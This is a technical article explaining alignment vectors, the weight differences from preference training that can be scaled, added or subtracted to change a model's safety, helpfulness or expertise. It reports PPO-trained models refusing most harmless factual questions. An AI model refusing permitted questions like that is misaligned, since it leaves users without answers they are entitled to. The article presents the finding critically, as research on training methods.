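# Alignment vectors: adjusting a language model's preferences by adding and subtracting weight differences

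## What an alignment vector is

An alignment vector is a language model's weights after preference training minus its weights before, calculated weight by weight. Adding the whole vector to the original model recovers the trained model. Without further training, engineers can also add half the vector for a milder version of the trained behaviour, or subtract it to push the behaviour the other way. The technique is a form of model merging, in which engineers build new models by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones. Researchers have used it to adjust how safe, how detailed or how expert a model's answers are.

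### Weights and next-token scores

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write this function as g with parameters θ. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the function, and θ stands for the whole list of them. Mistral-7B, for example, has about seven billion. Training changes these numbers to improve the predictions, and afterward they normally stay fixed.

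The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If there were only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between logits matters. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Any change to the weights can alter the logits and therefore everything the model writes.

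### Training on preferences

A language model that has only been pretrained on huge amounts of text continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completed it with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

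Part of that further training is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, still one token at a time. Preference training usually comes next, and it works on whole answers. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Lambert contrasts a brisk and a warm reply to somebody panicking about a presentation. An annotator who picks the warm reply has made a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expertly written answers.

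The older way to train on these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people choose, by the same formula that turns logits into probabilities: a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. Then they let the language model generate answers and adjust its weights to pursue this goal:

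maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_base(y|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model generates, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score, which E averages over many prompts and answers. The symbol π stands for the probabilities that the model being trained gives to answers, and π_base for the probabilities that the starting model gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its own training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

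The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much β matters. The ideal model multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 2.7 over the base model's when β = 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

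Direct preference optimization, or DPO, runs this relation backwards. If the ideal probabilities follow from the rewards, then a model's probabilities imply rewards, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. Write s(y) for the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model in training minus its logarithm under the base model. For each preference pair, DPO then minimises

loss = −log σ(β · s(preferred) − β · s(rejected))

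where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the comparison with the base model builds it in.

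### The vector and its strength

Call the weights before preference training θ_base and the weights after it θ_aligned. "Base model" here means the model from which preference training starts, which often has instruction tuning behind it already; elsewhere the phrase tends to mean a model with pretraining only. The alignment vector is θ_aligned − θ_base. It has one entry for every weight, so a model with seven billion weights has an alignment vector with seven billion entries. The edit is a single line:

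θ(λ) = θ_base + λ(θ_aligned − θ_base)

The number λ is the strength. If a model has two weights, (2, −1), and preference training moves them to (2.4, −1.3), the alignment vector is (0.4, −0.3). Different strengths give the following models.

| λ | Weights | What the model is |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1.6, −0.7) | The base model with the training change reversed |
| 0 | (2, −1) | The base model |
| 0.5 | (2.2, −1.15) | Halfway between base and aligned (interpolation) |
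| 1 | (2.4, −1.3) | The aligned model |
| 1.5 | (2.6, −1.45) | Half as far again as training went (extrapolation) |

Training produced only the models at λ = 0 and λ = 1. The rest are computed from those two models' weights, and whether their behaviour also changes linearly with λ has to be tested. If the toy model computed a logit by adding its two weights, the logit would rise linearly with λ, from 0.9 at λ = −1 to 1 for the base model, 1.05 at half strength and 1.1 for the aligned model. A real network passes its input through many layers, so its output need not change linearly. Scaling works as often as it does partly because fine-tuning tends to change the weights only a little, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

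Negative strengths need particular care because subtracting a vector reverses everything that training changed, wanted or not. *Geometry of Values* (2026), a study of ethical preferences, ran into this problem. Its base model had a strong position bias, meaning that its choice between options depended on their order, and preference training had also taught it to follow the output instructions properly. Subtracting the whole vector to reverse the preference made formatting and instruction-following worse. The researchers had to separate the instruction-following part first and reverse only the rest.

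### Origin in task arithmetic

The subtraction comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which calls the result a "task vector". The task can be anything one can fine-tune a model on, such as recognising traffic signs or judging whether a review is favourable. An alignment vector is a task vector where the task is to follow a preference.

They tried three operations. Adding the vectors of two image-recognition tasks produced one model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. A model combining all eight of their tasks kept 91.2%, while ordinary training on the eight tasks together reached 99.4%. Another operation combined vectors by analogy. To judge Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp examples, they took the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added a vector from plain text prediction on Yelp and subtracted the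 matching one from Amazon. A small version of the T5 language model reached 89.9% accuracy this way, compared with 88.6% when trained on Amazon labels and 91.1% when trained on Yelp labels. For the large version, the gain over Amazon training was 0.1 percentage points.

The remaining operation, negation, is the closest to alignment. To get GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to write less toxic text, Ilharco and colleagues first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. To test the result, they generated 1,000 texts using the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial", which was meant to provoke toxic output, and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. They also checked the model's general ability by measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia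 text, which shows how poorly a model predicts ordinary prose (lower is better).

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of equal size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

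The random vector is the most informative control. It changed the weights by the same amount but had no effect, so the toxic vector's direction mattered, not just its size. Training the model to fail at toxic comments removed them but also destroyed its ability to produce language. The small rise in perplexity after subtraction is less informative. The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 (in the notation above, λ from 0 down to −1) and reported the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original, so any rise had to be small. The experiment does show how much toxicity subtraction removed within that limit.

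The effect was weaker in smaller models. Subtraction took GPT-2 Medium from 4.3% to 1.8% and GPT-2 Small from 3.7% to 2.5%. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the researchers saw considerable room for improvement even in the large model.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the exercise on Llama-2-7B, a newer Meta model several times the size of GPT-2 Large, and found that plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively. It also damaged reasoning and general knowledge, because the toxic vector shared a component with the vectors of unrelated tasks. Subtraction worked once the researchers had filtered out the shared component using seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and instructions. The GPT-2 result shows that the method can work, but it is a poor guide to how well it will work on other models.

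Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if the two models have the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues tested it only on models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

### From task vectors to alignment

Alignment researchers soon saw a way to reduce preference training. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with instruction tuning and RLHF. They added the difference to a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 that they had trained further on Traditional Chinese text. GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale. The model with the added vector scored 7.03, compared with 6.13 for one fine-tuned on Chinese instructions in the usual way. Combining the two methods gave 7.37. Adding the vector also cut the average toxicity score from 0.16 to 0.07.

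Another Chinese version of Llama 2, without Chinese fine-tuning, scored 7.07 with the full chat vector and 4.61 with half of it. With Chinese fine-tuning, the scores were nearly the same (7.86 and 7.89). The model without fine-tuning may have needed the vector to follow instructions at all, whereas the fine-tuned one already could. Because the chat vector mixes instruction-following with preferences, it adjusts preferences less precisely than an alignment vector taken from preference training alone.

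In 2026, Song and Zheng described model merging as a mainstream part of language-model development, with safety and preference alignment among its uses. Researchers now also work with several preferences at once. For instance, *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes a direction for helpfulness with one for verbosity. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) use the name "alignment vector" in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and the University of Houston that appeared in 2026 conference proceedings as *MEAV*.

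Despite the phrase "inference time" in that title, the alignment happens mainly before inference, the stage at which a finished model answers prompts. Shahriar and colleagues had to build a set of preference data and complete a DPO training run before they had any vector to scale. They could choose λ afterwards. A company that already has the vector can therefore try a dozen strengths without a dozen training runs, but it would still need a training run to adjust a preference nobody has trained.

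## Deriving the vector: which two models to subtract

An alignment vector contains every difference between the weights of the two models it comes from, so the choice of models determines what it does. To derive one, engineers choose a base model, build preference pairs, train on them, subtract one model's weights from the other's, and check the result.

### Choosing the base model

Subtraction matches weights by position, so the two models must have the same architecture. They must also descend from the same starting weights, because a position has no fixed meaning in a neural network. For example, a layer might have two hidden units, one that reacts to questions and one that reacts to computer code. If an engineer swapped the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network would calculate the same outputs, but its weights would be in a different order. Subtracting the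 old weights from the new ones would then give a large vector even though the network's behaviour had not changed. Song and Zheng put the number of equivalent orderings at (n!)^L for a simple network with L hidden layers of n units each, which comes to 13,824 for three layers of four units.

Two models trained from separate random starting points end up with their neurons in unrelated orders. Fine-tuning keeps the order established in pretraining, so a given weight plays a similar part before and after, and the difference between its two values is meaningful.

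A published model's name does not reliably show which model it was fine-tuned from. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the released training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The instruction-tuned model had a similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, and 0.995 with a checkpoint in a separate branch of the repository. Altaf has not confirmed the cause with the developers. The difference between the two unrelated models still resembled a normal fine-tuning update. Its stable rank, a measure of how widely an update spreads over its possible directions, was 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real update. An engineer who looked only at the vector would have missed the mistake, so it helps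 to compare the models' full weights before subtracting them.

The best model to subtract is usually the checkpoint from just before preference training. If engineers subtract the pretrained model instead, as Huang and colleagues did for their chat vector, the vector also contains the effects of instruction tuning and the chat format. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) describes the same problem in activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers often run the aligned model with chat markers around the prompt and the base model without them, so the difference reflects formatting as well as alignment.

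### Building the preference pairs

For small weight changes, the effect of each pair on the vector has a simple formula. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate the DPO update as a weighted sum with one term per pair:

θ_aligned − θ_base ≈ Σ Aᵢ Φᵢ

Φᵢ = β(∇ log π_base(preferred answer) − ∇ log π_base(rejected answer))

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the log-probability of the answer. Φᵢ is therefore the direction of weight change that most quickly makes the model favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Aᵢ is the total push that pair i receives during training.

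If the two answers share much of their wording, the shared words contribute equally to both gradients and largely cancel. Sasaki and Sato examined Φ in five models with 124 million to 9 billion weights and found that more than 90% of its entries were close to zero. When they used the preferred answer alone, as in instruction tuning, only 4–20% were close to zero. If the answers differ in topic or format, their gradients don't cancel in this way, and those differences can enter the vector along with the preference. To get a vector for politeness, it therefore helps to pair a polite and a rude version of the same answer.

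The weights Aᵢ become very uneven, with the hardest pairs weighted most. After three passes through the data with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tenth of the pairs held 52% of the total weight. A mislabeled pair is likely to be in that tenth, because its label conflicts with the pattern in the other pairs. Such errors are common in generated data. *Geometry of Values* used GPT-4o to write 12,000 moral dilemmas with two options each, and an automatic validator then proposed corrections to 4,055 of them, including swapped labels.

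### Training, subtracting and checking

The training run is ordinary DPO, but storing the weights at low precision can erase many of the changes it makes. Developers often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap. Preference training makes many changes that small. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bfloat16 during training, 77–98% of the weights never changed. When he kept them in a 32-bit format, no more than about one in 100,000 stayed the same. Engineers who intend to scale a vector should save both models in the 32-bit format, because multiplying by λ cannot restore changes lost to rounding.

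The subtraction takes almost no computing. Adding the full vector back to the base model checks the arithmetic, but doesn't show that the vector contains the intended preference. To test whether it does, Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, once on real preference labels and once with half the labels swapped at random, which left no preference to learn. The two updates had almost the same shape and ran along the same directions. The strongest direction held 5.8% of the update's squared size with the real labels and 5.7% with the scrambled ones. He used only one model and a modest preference strength, so the match may be less close elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to judge a vector by the behaviour it produces on new prompts, compared with a control vector from scrambled labels.

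### Subtracting the opposite model instead of the base

The plain construction is aligned minus base. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use a contrastive alignment vector, for which they train a second model to have the opposite preference:

contrastive vector = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

Training the second model required no new data. The researchers swapped the labels in every pair, so that the less helpful answer counted as the preferred one, and ran DPO again from the same base. They instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then made vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness in each. The pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

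Their sample answers show what the models learn from the swapped labels. Helpfulness here doesn't include safety, so when asked how to traffic people by force or deception, the helpful model started to give advice, while the unhelpful one turned the question into a statement and stopped. The harmless model refused, and the harmful one suggested a method.

With two training runs per preference instead of one, the method costs twice as much. For Llama-3.1-8B, the four runs took about four hours on eight H100 GPUs. In return, the subtraction removes whatever the two runs have in common. Call the helpful model's update a and the unhelpful model's update b, both measured from the base. Each consists of a shared part, (a + b)/2, and an opposed part:

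a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

The contrastive vector a − b is twice the opposed part. The shared part, which might include a habit of answering in the dataset's style, cancels.

The more nearly opposite the two updates are, the smaller the shared part there is to remove. In Sasaki and Sato's approximation, swapping the labels changes the sign of every Φᵢ and so reverses the whole update. Their equations therefore imply, though they don't say so themselves, that a and b would have a cosine similarity of −1 and no shared part. Liang and colleagues measured much weaker opposition between the updates.

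| Model | Helpful and unhelpful updates | Harmless and harmful updates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.652 | −0.607 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.711 | −0.677 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.496 | −0.467 |

If a and b have the same length, the shared part makes up (1 + cosine)/2 of each update's squared length. That is 14% for helpfulness in Llama-3.1-8B and 27% for harmlessness in Mistral-7B. So the linear formula is a fair first approximation, but real training differs from it enough that the second run adds something.

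### A better vector or a longer one

To find out whether the opposite models helped, Liang and colleagues compared the contrastive vectors with "positive-only" vectors (aligned minus base). In both cases they added the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors and scored the answers with two preference models, one for each quality. Higher scores are better, but they have no natural unit.

| Model | Helpfulness, positive-only | Helpfulness, contrastive | Harmlessness, positive-only | Harmlessness, contrastive |
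|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.370 | 1.385 | 1.968 | 3.585 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.454 | 2.003 | 1.265 | 3.250 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.778 | 1.342 | 1.233 | 2.465 |

The contrastive vectors won every comparison, and Liang and colleagues take this as confirmation of their approach. However, the contrastive vector is also much longer. For two updates of equal length,

length of (a − b) = length of a × √(2(1 − cosine))

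With a cosine of −0.71, the contrastive vector is 1.85 times as long as the positive-only one. Across the three models and two preferences, the ratio ranges from 1.71 to 1.85. The two vectors point in similar directions, about 22 degrees apart for helpfulness in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the contrastive vector at λ = 1 is therefore much like adding the positive-only vector at λ = 1.7, plus a smaller component perpendicular to it.

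The comparison did not account for this. Liang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the contrastive vectors, found that the scores peaked near λ = 1, and used that value. They also added the positive-only vectors at λ = 1, and do not report testing other strengths for them. If those vectors work best at around 1.8, the experiment used them at little more than half their best strength.

Results for Llama-3.2-3B give a rough sense of how much a longer step might explain. The base model scored −2.27 on harmlessness. The positive-only vectors raised that by 4.2 points and the contrastive ones by 5.9, which is 1.4 times the gain for a step about 1.8 times as long. The longer step alone could therefore explain the difference, without the contrastive direction being any better, though this estimate is loose because the experiment added two preferences at once and scores may not rise evenly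 with length. Adding the positive-only vector at several strengths above 1 and comparing the best result with the contrastive one would test this with little compute. Until someone does, a team that already has a plain alignment vector has little reason to train an opposite model before trying a higher λ.

### DPO vectors and PPO vectors

Any preference-training method can produce the two models. Liang and colleagues repeated their procedure with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. They also asked each model 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that a model has no reason to refuse. GPT-4o rated every answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal).

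| Model | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO | Harmlessness, DPO | Harmlessness, PPO | Refusal, DPO | Refusal, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.385 | 1.888 | 3.585 | 5.475 | 0.164 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.003 | 2.474 | 3.250 | 5.926 | 0.101 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.342 | 0.317 | 2.465 | 3.110 | 0.263 | 0.825 |

For the two Llama models, PPO scores better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the last two columns show that the resulting models refuse most harmless questions, which makes them of little use. Refusing is an easy way to be harmless, but the helpfulness scores also rose despite the refusals. Relying on the preference models alone would therefore have led to choosing the wrong vectors.

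PPO vectors were also hard to reproduce. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. With DPO, the contrastive vectors for helpfulness were nearly identical across seeds, with a similarity of 0.999. With PPO, the similarity was only 0.257 for helpfulness and 0.208 for harmlessness. Yet the separate PPO updates were fairly similar across seeds, at 0.925 for the helpful model and 0.874 for the unhelpful one.

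This happens when the two updates in a subtraction are nearly the same. Most of what they contain cancels, and random variation between runs makes up much of the remainder. If the helpful and unhelpful updates are equally long, and equally similar whether they come from the same seed or different seeds, the published figures imply a cosine between them of about +0.86 for PPO and −0.71 for DPO. By this estimate, PPO changed both models in mostly the same way, regardless of which answers it was supposed to reward.

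Liang and colleagues suspect that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward. Their settings suggest another possible cause, a large extra loss term of the kind that keeps a model training on ordinary text during PPO, which would move both models in the same direction. In either case, the contrastive construction works poorly when opposite training runs produce similar models. Measuring the cosine between the two updates before subtracting them would reveal the problem.

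### Reversing a preference without breaking the model

The shared part of an update causes the most trouble when engineers subtract a vector to reverse a preference. The clearest example is the failed reversal in *Geometry of Values*, which fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion weights on dilemmas between two of three values: honesty, justice and autonomy. The models had to answer with a single letter, A or B, and after training they picked the option that matched the trained value more than 98% of the time.

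The researchers then subtracted the update for "honesty over justice" from the base model, hoping to get "justice over honesty". The resulting model produced what they call "invalid and garbage responses", and they report no score for it. They attribute the failure to the instruction-following component, which the subtraction had reversed along with the preference.

Their repair uses two further models, trained on opposite sides of a different conflict, for instance "justice over autonomy" and "autonomy over justice".

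1. Subtract the base from the "honesty over justice" model to get the full update, S.
2. Average the updates of the two further models. Their opposite preferences should cancel and leave what both learned, which is how to follow the instructions. Call this I.
3. Calculate how much of I is in S, using α = (S · I)/(I · I), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
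4. Remove that amount to get the preference alone, P = S − αI.
5. Build the reversed model as θ_base + γ₁I − γ₂P, which adds instruction-following and subtracts the preference.
6. Try different values of γ₁ and γ₂ on a separate set of dilemmas and keep the best pair.

Suppose a model has two weights, with S = (3, 1) and I = (2, 0). Then α = 6/4 = 1.5 and P = (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1). Subtracting S would have moved the first weight, which handles the instructions, by 3 in the wrong direction. The repaired edit moves that weight in the right direction and reverses only the second.

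Step 2 reverses the contrastive construction, in which Liang and colleagues keep the difference between two opposite updates and discard the average. Here the researchers retain the average because they need it to keep the model working.

The repair worked for most of the reversed preferences. The researchers report accuracy as a share of what a model reaches when fine-tuned directly on the reversed preference. The one-billion-weight model reached at least 93% of that level for the conflict between justice and autonomy and at least 80% for the other two conflicts. For the larger model, the paper gives at least 96%, 97% or 98% in different places, except for honesty against justice in Hindi, which reached 85%. Results on 60 dilemmas written by people were similar. The directly fine-tuned models were almost perfect, so the weakest of these results, 80%, corresponds to about 78% correct answers,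 compared with 50% for guessing. The best strengths were moderate, from 0.3 to 0.8 for γ₁ and from 0.3 to 0.7 for γ₂.

The essential step in the recipe is putting the instruction component back. Substituting P = S − αI into step 5 gives θ_base + (γ₁ + γ₂α)I − γ₂S, which is the base model plus some of I minus some of S. A search over two strengths could find the same model without steps 3 and 4. Removing the overlap makes γ₁ and γ₂ easier to tune, because γ₂ then no longer affects instruction-following.

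Producing one reversed model this way requires three other fine-tuned models, while a single fine-tuning run with swapped labels would produce it directly. The method makes more sense for a team with many preferences to reverse, because the team could reuse the same vector, I, for all of them, and the results depended little on which pair of models was used to derive it. The evidence also comes from small models that answer with one letter, so it does not show whether the reversed models could defend their choices in a paragraph.

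The researchers also tried combining the vectors for two conflicts to get the right answers for the third. For example, a model that ranks honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should rank honesty above autonomy. Even after an extensive search over vector strengths, these models answered almost at random. The vectors were more than 80 degrees apart, so they overlapped little. Fine-tuning had taught each model a rule for one conflict but had not given it a general ranking of values that vector arithmetic could extend.

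### Trimming and low-rank filtering

The methods so far use other trained models to clean a vector. Engineers can also filter a vector without them, on the assumption that its large components encode the preference and its small ones are noise.

Trimming sets the smallest entries to zero, so that (0.4, −0.3, 0.002, 0.001) becomes (0.4, −0.3, 0, 0). The widely used merging methods TIES-Merging and DARE also set entries to zero, to keep vectors from interfering with each other. Preference training may already do much of this trimming. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after DPO, PPO and similar training, and found that 68.5–96% of the weights had not changed. In the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3, DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged. Instruction tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

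Rounding probably explains part of this. Mukherjee and colleagues worked with bfloat16 checkpoints and counted differences of up to 0.00001 as zero, and Altaf's experience shows that bfloat16 can erase many small changes. Rounding cannot explain all of it, because they measured instruction tuning in the same way. The safest interpretation is that preference training changes most weights very little and a minority enough to survive rounding.

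That minority does seem to matter most. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO a second time, freezing every weight that had stayed the same in the first run. The second model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3 for the first, and 94% of its weights matched the first model's. This is encouraging for trimming, but trimming deletes changes after training, when the other weights can no longer adjust.

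Dropping whole layers is less promising, because almost all of them change by a similar amount. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* reports, however, that DPO changed the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, more than the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens.

Low-rank filtering works on one weight matrix at a time. It uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix's update into a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength, then keeps only the strongest few. A vector from a LoRA adapter, like those in *Geometry of Values*, is already low-rank because the adapter permits only a small number of patterns per matrix (4 or 16 in that study).

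Updates from full training don't compress as easily. Mukherjee and colleagues found that Tülu's DPO update used 99.8% of the patterns available to it. That figure overstates how spread out the update is, because it counts faint patterns the same as strong ones. Altaf also measured the patterns' strength. In his DPO update, the top pattern held only 5.8% of the total squared size, though that was about ten times the top pattern's share in random noise. Keeping 90% of the squared size took more than half of the patterns, so a filter that kept only the top few would remove most of the update.

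Filtering the vector by size might also keep the wrong part. In Altaf's experiment, scrambled labels produced the same directions as real ones, so the strongest patterns in a DPO update may come from the training text rather than the preference. Engineers can't separate the two by size alone, but they can with a second model that shows what training changes when the preference is different or absent. The repair in *Geometry of Values* worked this way, as did the filtering with seven other fine-tuned models that fixed toxicity subtraction in Llama-2-7B. Trimming and low-rank filtering take less compute, but engineers who use them need to test the filtered vector's behaviour again, as they would test a new one.

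## Setting the strength of one preference

An engineer who has an alignment vector still has to choose λ, and can tell little from the vector about which value will produce the desired behaviour. Shahriar and colleagues studied this choice by making separate vectors for medical, financial and legal advice, then varying λ to move a model between detailed expert answers, cautious general ones and polite refusals.

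### Questions with three levels of answer

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet write about 38,000 questions, split fairly evenly among the three domains. To get variety, they gave it short descriptions of people and asked what each might send to an online advice service. In one question, a 41-year-old accountant describes migraines that cause flashing lights and blind spots and have begun to disrupt her work.

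Claude then answered every question at three levels. An expert answer gives specific advice for the person's situation. A generic answer keeps to common knowledge and recommends seeing a professional. An avoidance answer only refers the person to a professional. Expert answers tended to be longest and avoidance answers shortest, so the researchers asked for random lengths to keep length from indicating the level.

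Three of the paper's co-authors sorted a sample of answers into levels as a check. They recognised almost 99% of the avoidance answers, but only about 83% of the expert answers and 82% of the generic ones. They confused expert and generic answers with each other about 17% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the levels may form a continuum. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, rated 50 expert answers per domain for correctness, giving average scores between 8.6 and 9.7 out of 10.

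The researchers started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and ran DPO once for each of three domains, using pairs that rank expert answers above generic ones and generic answers above avoidance. They set β to 0.1 and used a variant of the loss called IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between two answers instead of widening it without limit. They then subtracted the base weights from each trained model's weights to get one vector per domain, and tested the vectors on held-out questions at strengths in steps of 0.1.

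### How preference accuracy works

The main measure, preference accuracy, doesn't require the edited model to write anything. It uses the three answers that Claude has already written. For each answer r, with T tokens, the researchers calculate the mean log-probability that the edited model gives to a token:

m(r) = (1/T) · Σ log P(tᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

The question then counts towards whichever level has the highest m. Over a set of questions,

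preference accuracy of a level = questions on which that level has the highest m ÷ all questions

Despite the name, no answer is right or wrong here. The measure gives three shares that add up to 1.

Suppose that, for an invented question, the unedited model gives the expert answer a mean of −0.90, the generic answer −1.00 and the avoidance answer −1.24. Suppose also that these means change linearly with λ, by 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 per unit respectively. The question then counts as follows.

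| λ | Expert | Generic | Avoidance | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.29 | Expert |
| 0 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.24 | Expert |
| −0.7 | −1.18 | −1.14 | −1.17 | Generic |
| −1.2 | −1.38 | −1.24 | −1.12 | Avoidance |

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. If the expert answer had 300 tokens and the avoidance answer 80, their total log-probabilities at λ = 0 would be −270 and about −99, so the avoidance answer would score higher on totals despite its lower mean.

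Preference accuracy also ignores the size of the lead. At λ = −0.7 the generic answer is ahead by only 0.03, which counts as much as a lead of 3 would. If the three answers have similar scores on many questions, a small change in λ can move a large share of the questions from one level to another. Preference accuracy can therefore change steeply when the model changes only a little.

### Results in the three domains

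Shahriar and colleagues report the strengths at which each level came out on top, along with the unedited model.

| Domain | λ | Expert | Generic | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Medical | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Medical | −0.7 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Medical | −1.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Financial | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Financial | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |
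| Financial | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Financial | −1.4 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Legal | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Legal | −0.7 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Legal | −1.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both ends of the range work well by this measure. The researchers trained the model only towards expert answers, yet subtracting the resulting vector made refusals the most likely response to most questions.

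The unedited model already favoured expert answers on at least three-quarters of the questions, so adding the vector could change little. Financial expertise rose by only four points. Most of the change came at negative strengths, so in practice the three "expert" vectors mainly made the model answer less.

The same λ had different effects in different domains. The financial vector produced generic answers at −0.4, while the medical and legal vectors needed −0.7. One unit of λ is the full weight change from one training run, and some runs change the weights more than others. Reporting the length of the edit (λ times the vector's length) alongside λ makes vectors easier to compare. Activation steering is a related method that adds a direction to a model's activations while it generates text, without changing the weights. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports steering strengths in a similar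 way, both in absolute units and relative to the average activation difference from which the direction came.

### Why the generic level never dominates

Shahriar and colleagues call a level dominant if it has the largest share of answers and that share exceeds 33%. By this standard, they found a setting in each of the three domains where the generic level is dominant, but it accounts for less than half of the answers in all three. In the legal domain, 39% of answers are generic and 38% are avoidance.

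The average level of expertise can move smoothly with λ while individual answers remain hard to control, which weakens the claim that λ gives fine control over expertise. If avoiding the question scores 0, a generic answer 1 and an expert answer 2, the medical model at λ = −0.7 averages 0.96, close to the score for a generic answer. But a model that gave expert answers to half the questions and avoided the other half would average 1.

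Unclear labels explain only part of the problem. The human annotators often confused generic answers with expert ones, but confused generic answers with avoidance only about 1% of the time. Yet at the three generic settings, the model avoided 28–38% of the questions.

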